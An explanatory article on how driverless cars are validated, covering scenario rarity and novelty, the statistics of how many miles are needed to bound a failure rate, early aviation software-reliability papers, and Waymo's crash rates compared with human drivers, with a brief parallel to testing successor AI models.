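# Validating autonomous vehicles against rare and unknown unsafe scenarios, and what carries over to general-purpose AI successors

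## What validating a driverless car has to show

A driverless car makes all or part of a trip without a human driver. Before a company puts such cars on public roads, somebody has to judge whether they are safe enough. Validation is the work of gathering and weighing evidence for that judgement. A test fleet quickly gathers evidence about routine driving because it meets traffic lights, parked cars and lane changes all day. It gathers evidence slowly, if at all, about situations so rare that it may not meet them in years of testing, and about dangers that nobody at the company has thought of.

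### The system and where it may drive

Validation assesses the automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The document grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS only for Level 3 and above. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop unaided, so everyone on board is a passenger. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4.

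A Level 4 car may still get help from a remote assistant. In one of SAE International's examples, the car stops for a large object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and clears the car to drive over it. SAE International does not count this as driving, but the safety engineer Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes today's robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human driver, whose safety depends partly on whether the assistants have enough time and information to answer correctly. If so, validation has to cover the remote assistants as well as the software.

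Every Level 3 or Level 4 system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, such as road types, speeds, weather, times of day and places. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts along a set route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. An ODD makes the safety claim narrower and easier to support, since nobody has to show that the vehicle on the base can cope with a motorway at night. But the claim then depends on the vehicle staying inside its limits. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that older safety thinking left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Without a driver, the automated driving system (ADS) has to enforce its own limits, and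 it needs a safe response when sudden fog puts it outside them.

### Meeting a specification and being safe

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it is safe in real use. A system can pass verification and still be dangerous. Koopman and Widen give the example of a manufacturer that programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The software did what its designers intended, but this broke traffic law and led to a safety recall under NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

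Robotaxis are designed to stop in situations they cannot handle because stopping lowers the risk of a crash, but they may stop in the path of a fire engine. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. No incident definitively led to harm, according to Koopman and Widen, but each one took time and attention away from an emergency.

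They trace the gap to ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, which is based on the assumption that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. That assumption is easier to accept when a human driver can make up for whatever the designers left out. A later standard, ISO 21448, also covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

Both standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Neither requires a car that never crashes. Validation therefore has to estimate how often harm will occur and how severe it will be, and state how much of that risk is tolerable.

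### Failure rates and the human benchmark

A failure rate is the expected number of bad events of a defined kind per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation the count covers, usually measured in miles for cars. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024 over some 3.3 trillion vehicle miles, or roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

A crash count means very little without the number of miles driven. A robotaxi company with ten crashes in a year could have a very good or very bad safety record, depending on whether its cars drove ten million miles or a hundred thousand. Companies in the United States must report crashes that involve an automated driving system (ADS), but IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that they don't have to report how many miles their cars drive or whether a human was driving.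 Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, does provide its driverless mileage. When a company doesn't, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate.

To judge whether a rate is good, an assessor compares it with a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers produce the same events under comparable conditions. It is hard to match the events. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano et al., 2023) explains that the human figures have historically come from crashes reported to the police, while companies running an ADS report under a different standard. If two drivers scrape bumpers in a car park and settle it between themselves, the police never record it, but a robotaxi company may have to report the same scrape. Comparing the raw counts therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are. It is also hard to match the conditions, because a fleet that keeps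 to city streets doesn't face the same range of driving as the whole country's drivers, whose rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles includes trips on icy country roads at night.

Lawmakers have not settled on which human driver to compare an ADS with, either. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs ADS approval in the EU, treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the first global rules for these systems require them to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. (The version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) circulated it on 30 July; it counts as adopted unless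 more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.) The UN standard looks higher, because manually driven vehicles include those with drunk, exhausted or texting drivers, and a competent driver is presumably none of these. It is also harder to turn into a number, since crash statistics are not broken down by driver competence.

Koopman and Widen object to treating "fewer crashes than humans" as the whole of safety, partly because a fair baseline is hard to establish and partly because an average can hide where the harm falls. Of the 74 incidents that the San Francisco fire department reported, 11 took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. NHTSA has historically looked for specific defects and patterns of incidents without weighing them against a vehicle's overall record, so a car could beat the human benchmark and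 still face a recall.

### Rare, unknown and novel

A failure rate combines every kind of situation a car meets, so engineers write scenarios to examine situations one at a time. A scenario describes a sequence of events on the road, including the other road users and the surroundings. For example, a cyclist swings out around a parked van while a bus approaches from the other side. The EU rules distinguish nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and uneventful, from failure scenarios, in which a component breaks, and critical scenarios, which relate to "edge cases" such as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

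Unexpected and improbable are different properties, but writers often conflate them. An article in Tech Brew (2026) describes edge cases as "unexpected and rare" and quotes an analyst who calls them "the unknowns". *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) treats "edge case", "corner case" and "out-of-distribution scenario" as names for the same rare, challenging or risky situations, and says that whether a scenario counts as rare is subjective. It helps to ask separately how often a situation occurs, whether the developers have identified it, and whether the system's training data contained it.

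A scenario is rare if it occurs infrequently per mile driven. Koopman has seen runway crossings at naval air stations where a stop sign requires road traffic to give way to fighter jets. Few cars will ever meet one, but a developer who has heard of such crossings can easily add them to a list and train the system on simulated examples. The scenario is then no longer unexpected, though it is as rare as before. A growing fleet also meets rare events more often. An event that occurs once in ten million miles, for example, happens about every ten days in a fleet that drives a million miles a day.

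A scenario is unknown if the developers have not identified it, so it can become known without any change to the road or the software. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis after a nearby concert overloaded a mobile phone network, though the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. Concerts are scheduled in advance, and the engineers presumably understood that their cars depended on a network, but nobody seems to have considered that a concert could strand the cars by overloading it.

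An ADS relies heavily on machine learning, in which software learns statistical patterns from recorded examples. A situation is novel to the system if those examples leave it out, even if it is neither rare nor hard for an engineer to imagine, such as a person in a yellow raincoat. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

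Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define corner cases formally in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Let D be the set of a system's training examples and P_D their distribution. A new observation x, with its correct label y, is a corner case if and only if P_D(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data give it almost no probability. They prefer this definition to a list of odd situations partly because such lists can be wrong. One published taxonomy classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. The definition also implies that a corner case stops being one once developers add enough examples of it to the training data.

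A situation can be dangerous without being novel. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car may appear many times in the training data and still be hazardous, because the car has so little time to react. Schmidt and colleagues accept that their definition, which they apply to single images, does not capture this kind of risk. Koopman uses a broader idea of novelty. He holds that any mistake by the car shows that its training under-represented something, unless the equipment was defective. That may be true, but it identifies novelty only after a mistake, which is of little use to an assessor who has to decide beforehand.

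A hazard can also be common on the road yet unknown to the developers. One robotaxi was following an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. Its sensors detected both halves, but the tracking software followed the front half and disregarded the rear one, and the car drove into the back of the bus. Such buses run all day in many cities, so the developers probably knew about them. But they presumably didn't know how their software would behave behind one, since it is hard to believe the company would have found the fault and left it in place. The crash also doesn't show that articulated buses were missing from the training data, so the developers' lack of knowledge may have been the only one of the three properties present.

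More driving or simulation will produce more encounters with a rare scenario, and retraining on new data can, if it works, teach the system to handle a novel one. But developers can't aim either remedy at a hazard that no one has identified.

### The circular difficulty

Large-scale driving would eventually expose all these hazards and yield a failure rate that needed little further argument, but the evidence is needed before large-scale driving can be authorised. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries by test-driving alone. It calls this impossible as a requirement for release. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in a mailing-list post quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), agrees. He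 adds that accident-free miles support an inference about future safety only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, a condition that a company breaks each time it improves its software.

Regulators have responded by asking for other kinds of evidence and limiting deployment. The UN rules call for simulation, track tests and real-world trials before approval, an audited safety management system, and continuous monitoring once the cars are in service. The EU has allowed fully automated vehicles onto the market since 2022, with a cap of 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that cap, starting with automated valet parking, where the car moves within a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. These measures only partly resolve the circularity. A simulator reproduces only the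 situations that somebody built into it, and a small fleet limits the harm an unknown hazard can do but also takes a long time to encounter one.

Comparing AI models raises a similar difficulty. A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of data, that can do many different tasks, from answering questions to writing software or running errands on a computer. A successor is a new version or model that replaces an earlier one and must be checked afresh, so an updated ADS is also a successor. A successor may do at least as well as the old model on every one of ten thousand test tasks and still behave differently in a situation that none of them resembled, such as a long job in which two people's instructions conflict halfway through. The likeness to cars is limited, partly because developers seldom confine a model to anything as definite as an ODD. But as with cars,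 the situation that reveals the change may first arise in widespread use, which is too late for a comparison meant to help decide whether to allow that use.

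## How many miles it takes to bound a failure rate

Kalra and Paddock published their estimate of decades or centuries of driving in 2016, and a few lines of statistics are enough to reproduce it. They calculated what miles alone can show about a car's failure rate. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their hypothetical test fleet had 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, or about 22 million miles a year.

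### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. Its reliability R, the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, is 1 − F, and the probability of getting through n miles in a row is R^n. For a car exactly as deadly as the benchmark, R^n falls to 5% when n reaches 275 million. A deadlier car would have an even smaller chance of a clean record over that distance. So if a fleet does drive 275 million miles without a death, either its death rate is below the benchmark or it has had luck of a kind that comes at most one time in twenty. In statistical language, it has shown with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the benchmark. In general, the confidence C after n failure-free miles, and the distance needed for a given confidence, are

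C = 1 − R^n

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so about 3/λ units of exposure without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ. Human drivers at the benchmark rate cause one death per 92 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive about three times that far without a death, which would take the 100 cars 12.5 years. The same rule applies to other units of exposure, such as conversations with an AI model. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 uses the rule to set a test distance in a worked example about automatic emergency brakes.

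The multiplier of 3 is for 95% confidence. At 99% it is 4.6, which raises the distance to 422 million miles. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, it is 0.69, and 64 million miles are enough.

Confidence in this classical sense describes how unlikely a clean record would be if the car were worse than claimed. It is not the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make this distinction in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

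A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would fail about one time in four.

### Allowing for deaths

An assessor can instead plan a longer test that tolerates a death or two. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If a fleet at the benchmark rate would expect m deaths over the test distance, its probability of having k or fewer is

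P(X ≤ k) = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!)

The test has to be long enough to bring this probability down to 5%. With no deaths allowed, m must be 3.00, as before. With one death it must be 4.74, and with two 6.30. Dividing by the benchmark rate gives 435 million miles with one death allowed and 578 million with two. The longer tests fail fewer safe fleets. The fleet with half the human death rate would pass the two-death test 39% of the time, compared with 22% when no deaths are allowed.

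Before the test starts, the company has to choose its mileage and how many deaths to allow. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the company may not extend a failed test, because each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass. Suppose a company plans to stop at 275 million miles but lets itself continue to 435 million if there has been one death. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Allowing a second extension, to 578 million miles and two deaths, would raise the figure to 9.4%.

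### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

To estimate the rate itself rather than an upper bound on it, an assessor divides deaths by miles, and the precision depends on the number of deaths. A count of x has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√x. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would take 400 years to drive.

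Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was better than human drivers, if its true death rate was 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and this fleet about 43. The gap of 11 is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But 43 is only the expected count. About half the time chance would produce more deaths than that, and the test would miss a real improvement. The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power, which here is 50%. The general formula is

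n = λ₁ × ((z_α + z_β) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate. The term z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of wrongly passing a car that is no better than human drivers. The term z_β sets the power, and is 0 for 50% and 0.842 for 80%. Raising the power to 80% takes the distance from 5 billion to 11 billion miles, or 518 years. If the fleet were only 5% better than human drivers, it would need 215 billion.

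A more lenient rule would shorten the test. Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority tests, which check only whether a car is at most slightly worse than the benchmark. If regulators would accept a death rate up to 10% above the human one, the fleet that is really 20% better could pass with 80% power after about 5 billion miles, which would still take more than two centuries.

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so they take far fewer miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, with the time the 100 cars would need:

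| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
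| A rate 20% below the human one, at 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A company could therefore learn its crash rate in a few years of testing. To estimate a death rate from that, it would have to assume that its cars' crashes are as likely to kill as human drivers' crashes, and the mileage alone doesn't support that assumption.

### Where the approximation fails

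The formula for the miles needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution. Kalra and Paddock say that this works when the expected number of failures is above 30. At 50% power, that condition holds only for improvements of up to about 23%, but their charts cover much larger improvements. Beyond an improvement of 62%, the fleet's expected number of deaths in the test is less than one.

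The formula's results there are badly wrong. For a fleet 90% better than human drivers, it gives 31 million miles, a ninth of the distance needed with no deaths. Over 31 million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would cause only a third of a death on average. It would have no deaths, and so wrongly pass the test, 72% of the time, when the intended rate is 5%. At 80% power the formula gives 70 million miles, while the exact Poisson calculation gives 435 million with one death allowed. The better fleet would pass that test 92% of the time.

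Zhao and colleagues used the formula in a comparison of methods, where it gives 243 million miles for a case with one death. That is less than the 275 million miles a fleet needs with no deaths. After one death in 243 million miles, the exact 95% upper bound is 1.95 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses exact intervals for its own sample sizes and notes that approximate ones need extra care to remain conservative. Correcting the mistake makes the required distances longer, so the case against relying on test-driving still holds.

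### What the calculation takes for granted

Even the exact distances are correct only if the failure rate is constant. A car is surely more likely to fail on an unlit road in the rain than on a dry, empty one, but this variation matters little as long as the mix of roads and weather stays the same, because the number of failures over a long distance then follows the average rate. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. The approximation is misleading when the average rate drifts, because the earlier miles were then driven by a car that was better or worse than the present one.

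Independence is harder to defend. The Poisson model treats simultaneous events as practically impossible, but one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes would be better than counting deaths, but there are fewer of them. If every fatal crash killed two people, the benchmark rate would halve and the failure-free distance required would double to 550 million miles. Cars in a fleet also share their software and often their phone network, so one flaw can affect many of them on the same day. A clean record is weaker evidence against failures that come in clusters, because a cluster may not have occurred yet.

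Nor does the software stay unchanged for 275 million miles, as Strigini's condition requires. Koopman, in the same mailing-list thread as Jones, suggests that updates may come every week. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) finds three software versions in its crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 alone. A repair can also add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time. This makes the tests that tolerate deaths somewhat unreal, because they describe a company that leaves its software alone after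 one of its cars has killed someone. (Conservative Bayesian inference, which also counts evidence from before the road test, can cut the failure-free distance to 69 million miles, but only for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.)

The test miles also have to resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. By the same reasoning, 275 million miles in a dry, sunny city put no bound on the death rate in snow. Test cars have also usually had a trained operator at the wheel, ready to take over. When the operator takes over, the developers have to reconstruct what the car would have done alone, so the accuracy of the death count depends on that reconstruction.

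Finally, Kalra and Paddock treat the human benchmark as a known number, though they admit that it is not. One year's figures only estimate the underlying rate, although with 32,719 deaths the sampling error is under 1%. Under-reporting matters more for injuries and crashes, and one study they cite estimates that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Across that range, the failure-free distance needed varies from 214 to 272 million miles.

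Where the baseline death rate is measured makes a larger difference to the mileage required. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses German figures for 2019, which were 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres on all roads and 1.1 on motorways. A fleet would need 465 million failure-free miles to show that it matches the rate for all roads, and 1.7 billion for the motorway rate. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline.

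In his reply to Jones, Strigini still defended the calculation as a best-case check that assumes every mile counts as relevant evidence. If a company has driven too few miles to support a safety claim under that assumption, those miles cannot support the claim in less favourable conditions either.

### The aircraft papers of 1993

Two papers from 1993 had already reached the same conclusion about aircraft. Peter Ladkin, who started the thread Jones contributed to, was disappointed that the RAND study cited neither. The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) flight hours, and both papers examined whether anyone could show that software met such a target.

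In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before failing. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. Fitted to a published debugging experiment, one such model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently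 of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Testing long enough to prove that joint failures are rare enough would take about as long as proving the reliability of the whole system directly.

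Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after watching a system run for a time t₀ without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion, they derive the probability that it will run for a further time t as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀ this is one half, so the observer can give only even odds that the system will last as long again. For cars, Zhao and colleagues show that a Bayesian assessor who starts with a uniform prior, treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, needs the same distance as the RAND method to within one mile. After the 275 million miles without a death that give 95% confidence of matching human drivers, this assessor can therefore give only even odds that the next 275 million will also pass without one.

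Stronger conclusions require stronger prior beliefs, which Littlewood and Strigini doubted anyone could justify. A company's record with earlier products would provide only limited support. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, far from certainty about a failure rate of one in a billion.

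These results show that watching a system work for any feasible time provides too little evidence to confirm a very low failure rate, and better statistics cannot supply what is missing. A system whose failure rate cannot be confirmed this way may still be safe. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, though people could know this only after long use of many copies. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly believe that driverless cars could become safer than human drivers even though direct proof is out of reach.

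The papers also don't set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that even sympathetic readers thought they had set one, often at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can afford. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible for other programs too, though it is then uncertain whether the simulation and the automatic checking of its results are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also object that some people have used their argument to excuse regulators from asking for numbers at all.

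Failure rates are easier to bound for cars than for aircraft. At 25 mph, the human benchmark is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, some 270 times the aviation limit. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for rates below one failure in 10 million hours, so a car that only matches human drivers falls just short of it. A large fleet can drive the required distance in years or even months, whereas no airliner programme could fly a billion hours before certification.

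### A new car and a fleet already in service

In December 2025, Jones objected to the assumption of only 100 cars. Jones argued that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 mph, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. The arithmetic is correct, and the same fleet would reach 275 million miles in just over five months.

Strigini replied that the RAND study addressed whether anyone can show that a car is safe enough to allow its mass operation, which is a different question from whether a car has proved safe enough after a period of mass operation. He gave the example of the US aviation regulator, which knows from past statistics that most airliner types have had few accidents. When it certifies a new type, it still has to judge whether this one will be among the rare types that kill many passengers before somebody corrects the design. A fleet of 100,000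 cars is already mass operation, so its miles are driven too late to inform the decision to allow it. If the new car turned out to be ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die in those five months, compared with three if people had driven the same distance.

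## What driverless mileage has shown so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Waymo's fleet can't pass that test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. But its cars have driven far enough for a good estimate of how often they are in crashes that injure someone. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for a comparable estimate.

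Waymo's latest results, announced on 24 September 2026, cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
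| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The rate for serious injury or death is based on only 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The rate is uncertain because there were so few events, and its exact 95% interval is 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. Even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate.

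### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles, and they leave out freeways because the fleet has driven too few miles there for a separate comparison.

They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car in a collision corresponds to one of those drivers. Police-reported crashes include 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

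NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers correct the human injury rate for this, which raises it by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit these five cities, and the published confidence intervals don't include that uncertainty. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags aren't corrected for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look a little better than they are.

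Location matters more, because robotaxis do much of their work in dense districts, where human drivers also crash more often. The researchers therefore divide each city into small areas and weight the human crash rate in each by the miles Waymo drives there. This means the human benchmark changes as the fleet moves. In the tables to March 2026, Waymo gave San Francisco a benchmark of 0.44 serious crashes per million miles. Three months later it was 0.39, presumably because the cars had spread into quieter parts of the Bay Area. The weighting doesn't account for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. The results also provide no evidence about winter driving, since none of the five cities gets much snow.

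Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, which keeps the comparison consistent because police records omit untouched vehicles too. But if a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the collision does not count against it.

### Where the reductions are

Waymo breaks its results down by type of crash. In the table below, "expected" is the number the benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance, and a dash means Waymo does not list that type separately for that outcome. In a secondary crash, an earlier collision between other vehicles goes on to involve the Waymo car.

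| Type of crash | Airbag crashes: expected | Airbag crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: expected | Injury crashes: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 241 | 12 | 404 | 15 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 23 | 3 | 68 | 12 |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | 169 | 88 |
| Secondary | 30 | 19 | 55 | 23 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | – | – |
| With a pedestrian | – | – | 93 | 7 |
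| With a cyclist | – | – | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | – | – | 43 | 8 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the ones for head-on and secondary crashes with an airbag deployment. The cars had nine head-on crashes, 31% fewer than the 13 expected of human drivers, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have nine or fewer about one time in six. The cars may well be better at avoiding head-on crashes, but there have been too few to tell.

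The largest reductions are in crashes that a careful driver can prevent on their own. A car that never speeds or runs a red light will seldom hit a lamp post or cause a collision at a junction, but it can do less about a driver who runs into it from behind. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them.

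### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large reduction by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and events that did not qualify, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, which left 736 crashes. They then read each crash description and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. This method dealt with under-reporting without assuming how many crashes human drivers conceal, but it relied on the researchers' judgement.

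They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

Results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

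Estimates of the human benchmark also vary widely in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's latest estimate is 6.71. Removing Waymo's correction for under-reporting lowers its estimate only to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap is presumably geographical, since the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts where its cars work. Waymo's injury crash rate was below the human benchmark in both studies, by 76% in the IIHS study and 90% in its own. But two careful teams' estimates of the human rate differ about fivefold, so the statistical intervals understate the real uncertainty.

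The IIHS study was also too small to show much about some road users. It found three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. The study was not wholly independent, because the mileage figures came from Waymo.

In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, which left fewer people to injure. A robotaxi that crashed as often as a human driver would still have a lower injury rate. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, which answers most of the objection.

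Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports and more closely reflect who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers in two studies, but it worked with Waymo, so the studies are only partly external. Waymo reports that over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. Over 25 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared only with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

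### Deaths and serious injuries

A difference in crash rates between driverless cars and human drivers becomes statistically significant sooner when it is large and when human drivers would be expected to have many crashes. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives an example from Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles by March. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had none. A fleet no better than human drivers would do as well 30% of the time. Human drivers would have had about 35 injury crashes, and Waymo had 5. The chance that a fleet no better than human drivers would have so few is less than one in a billion.

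Deaths are much rarer than either. Up to August 2026, Waymo cars had been in three fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reports that a passenger in another car died. In September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another vehicle then struck the rider. In the third crash, in Dallas, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*).

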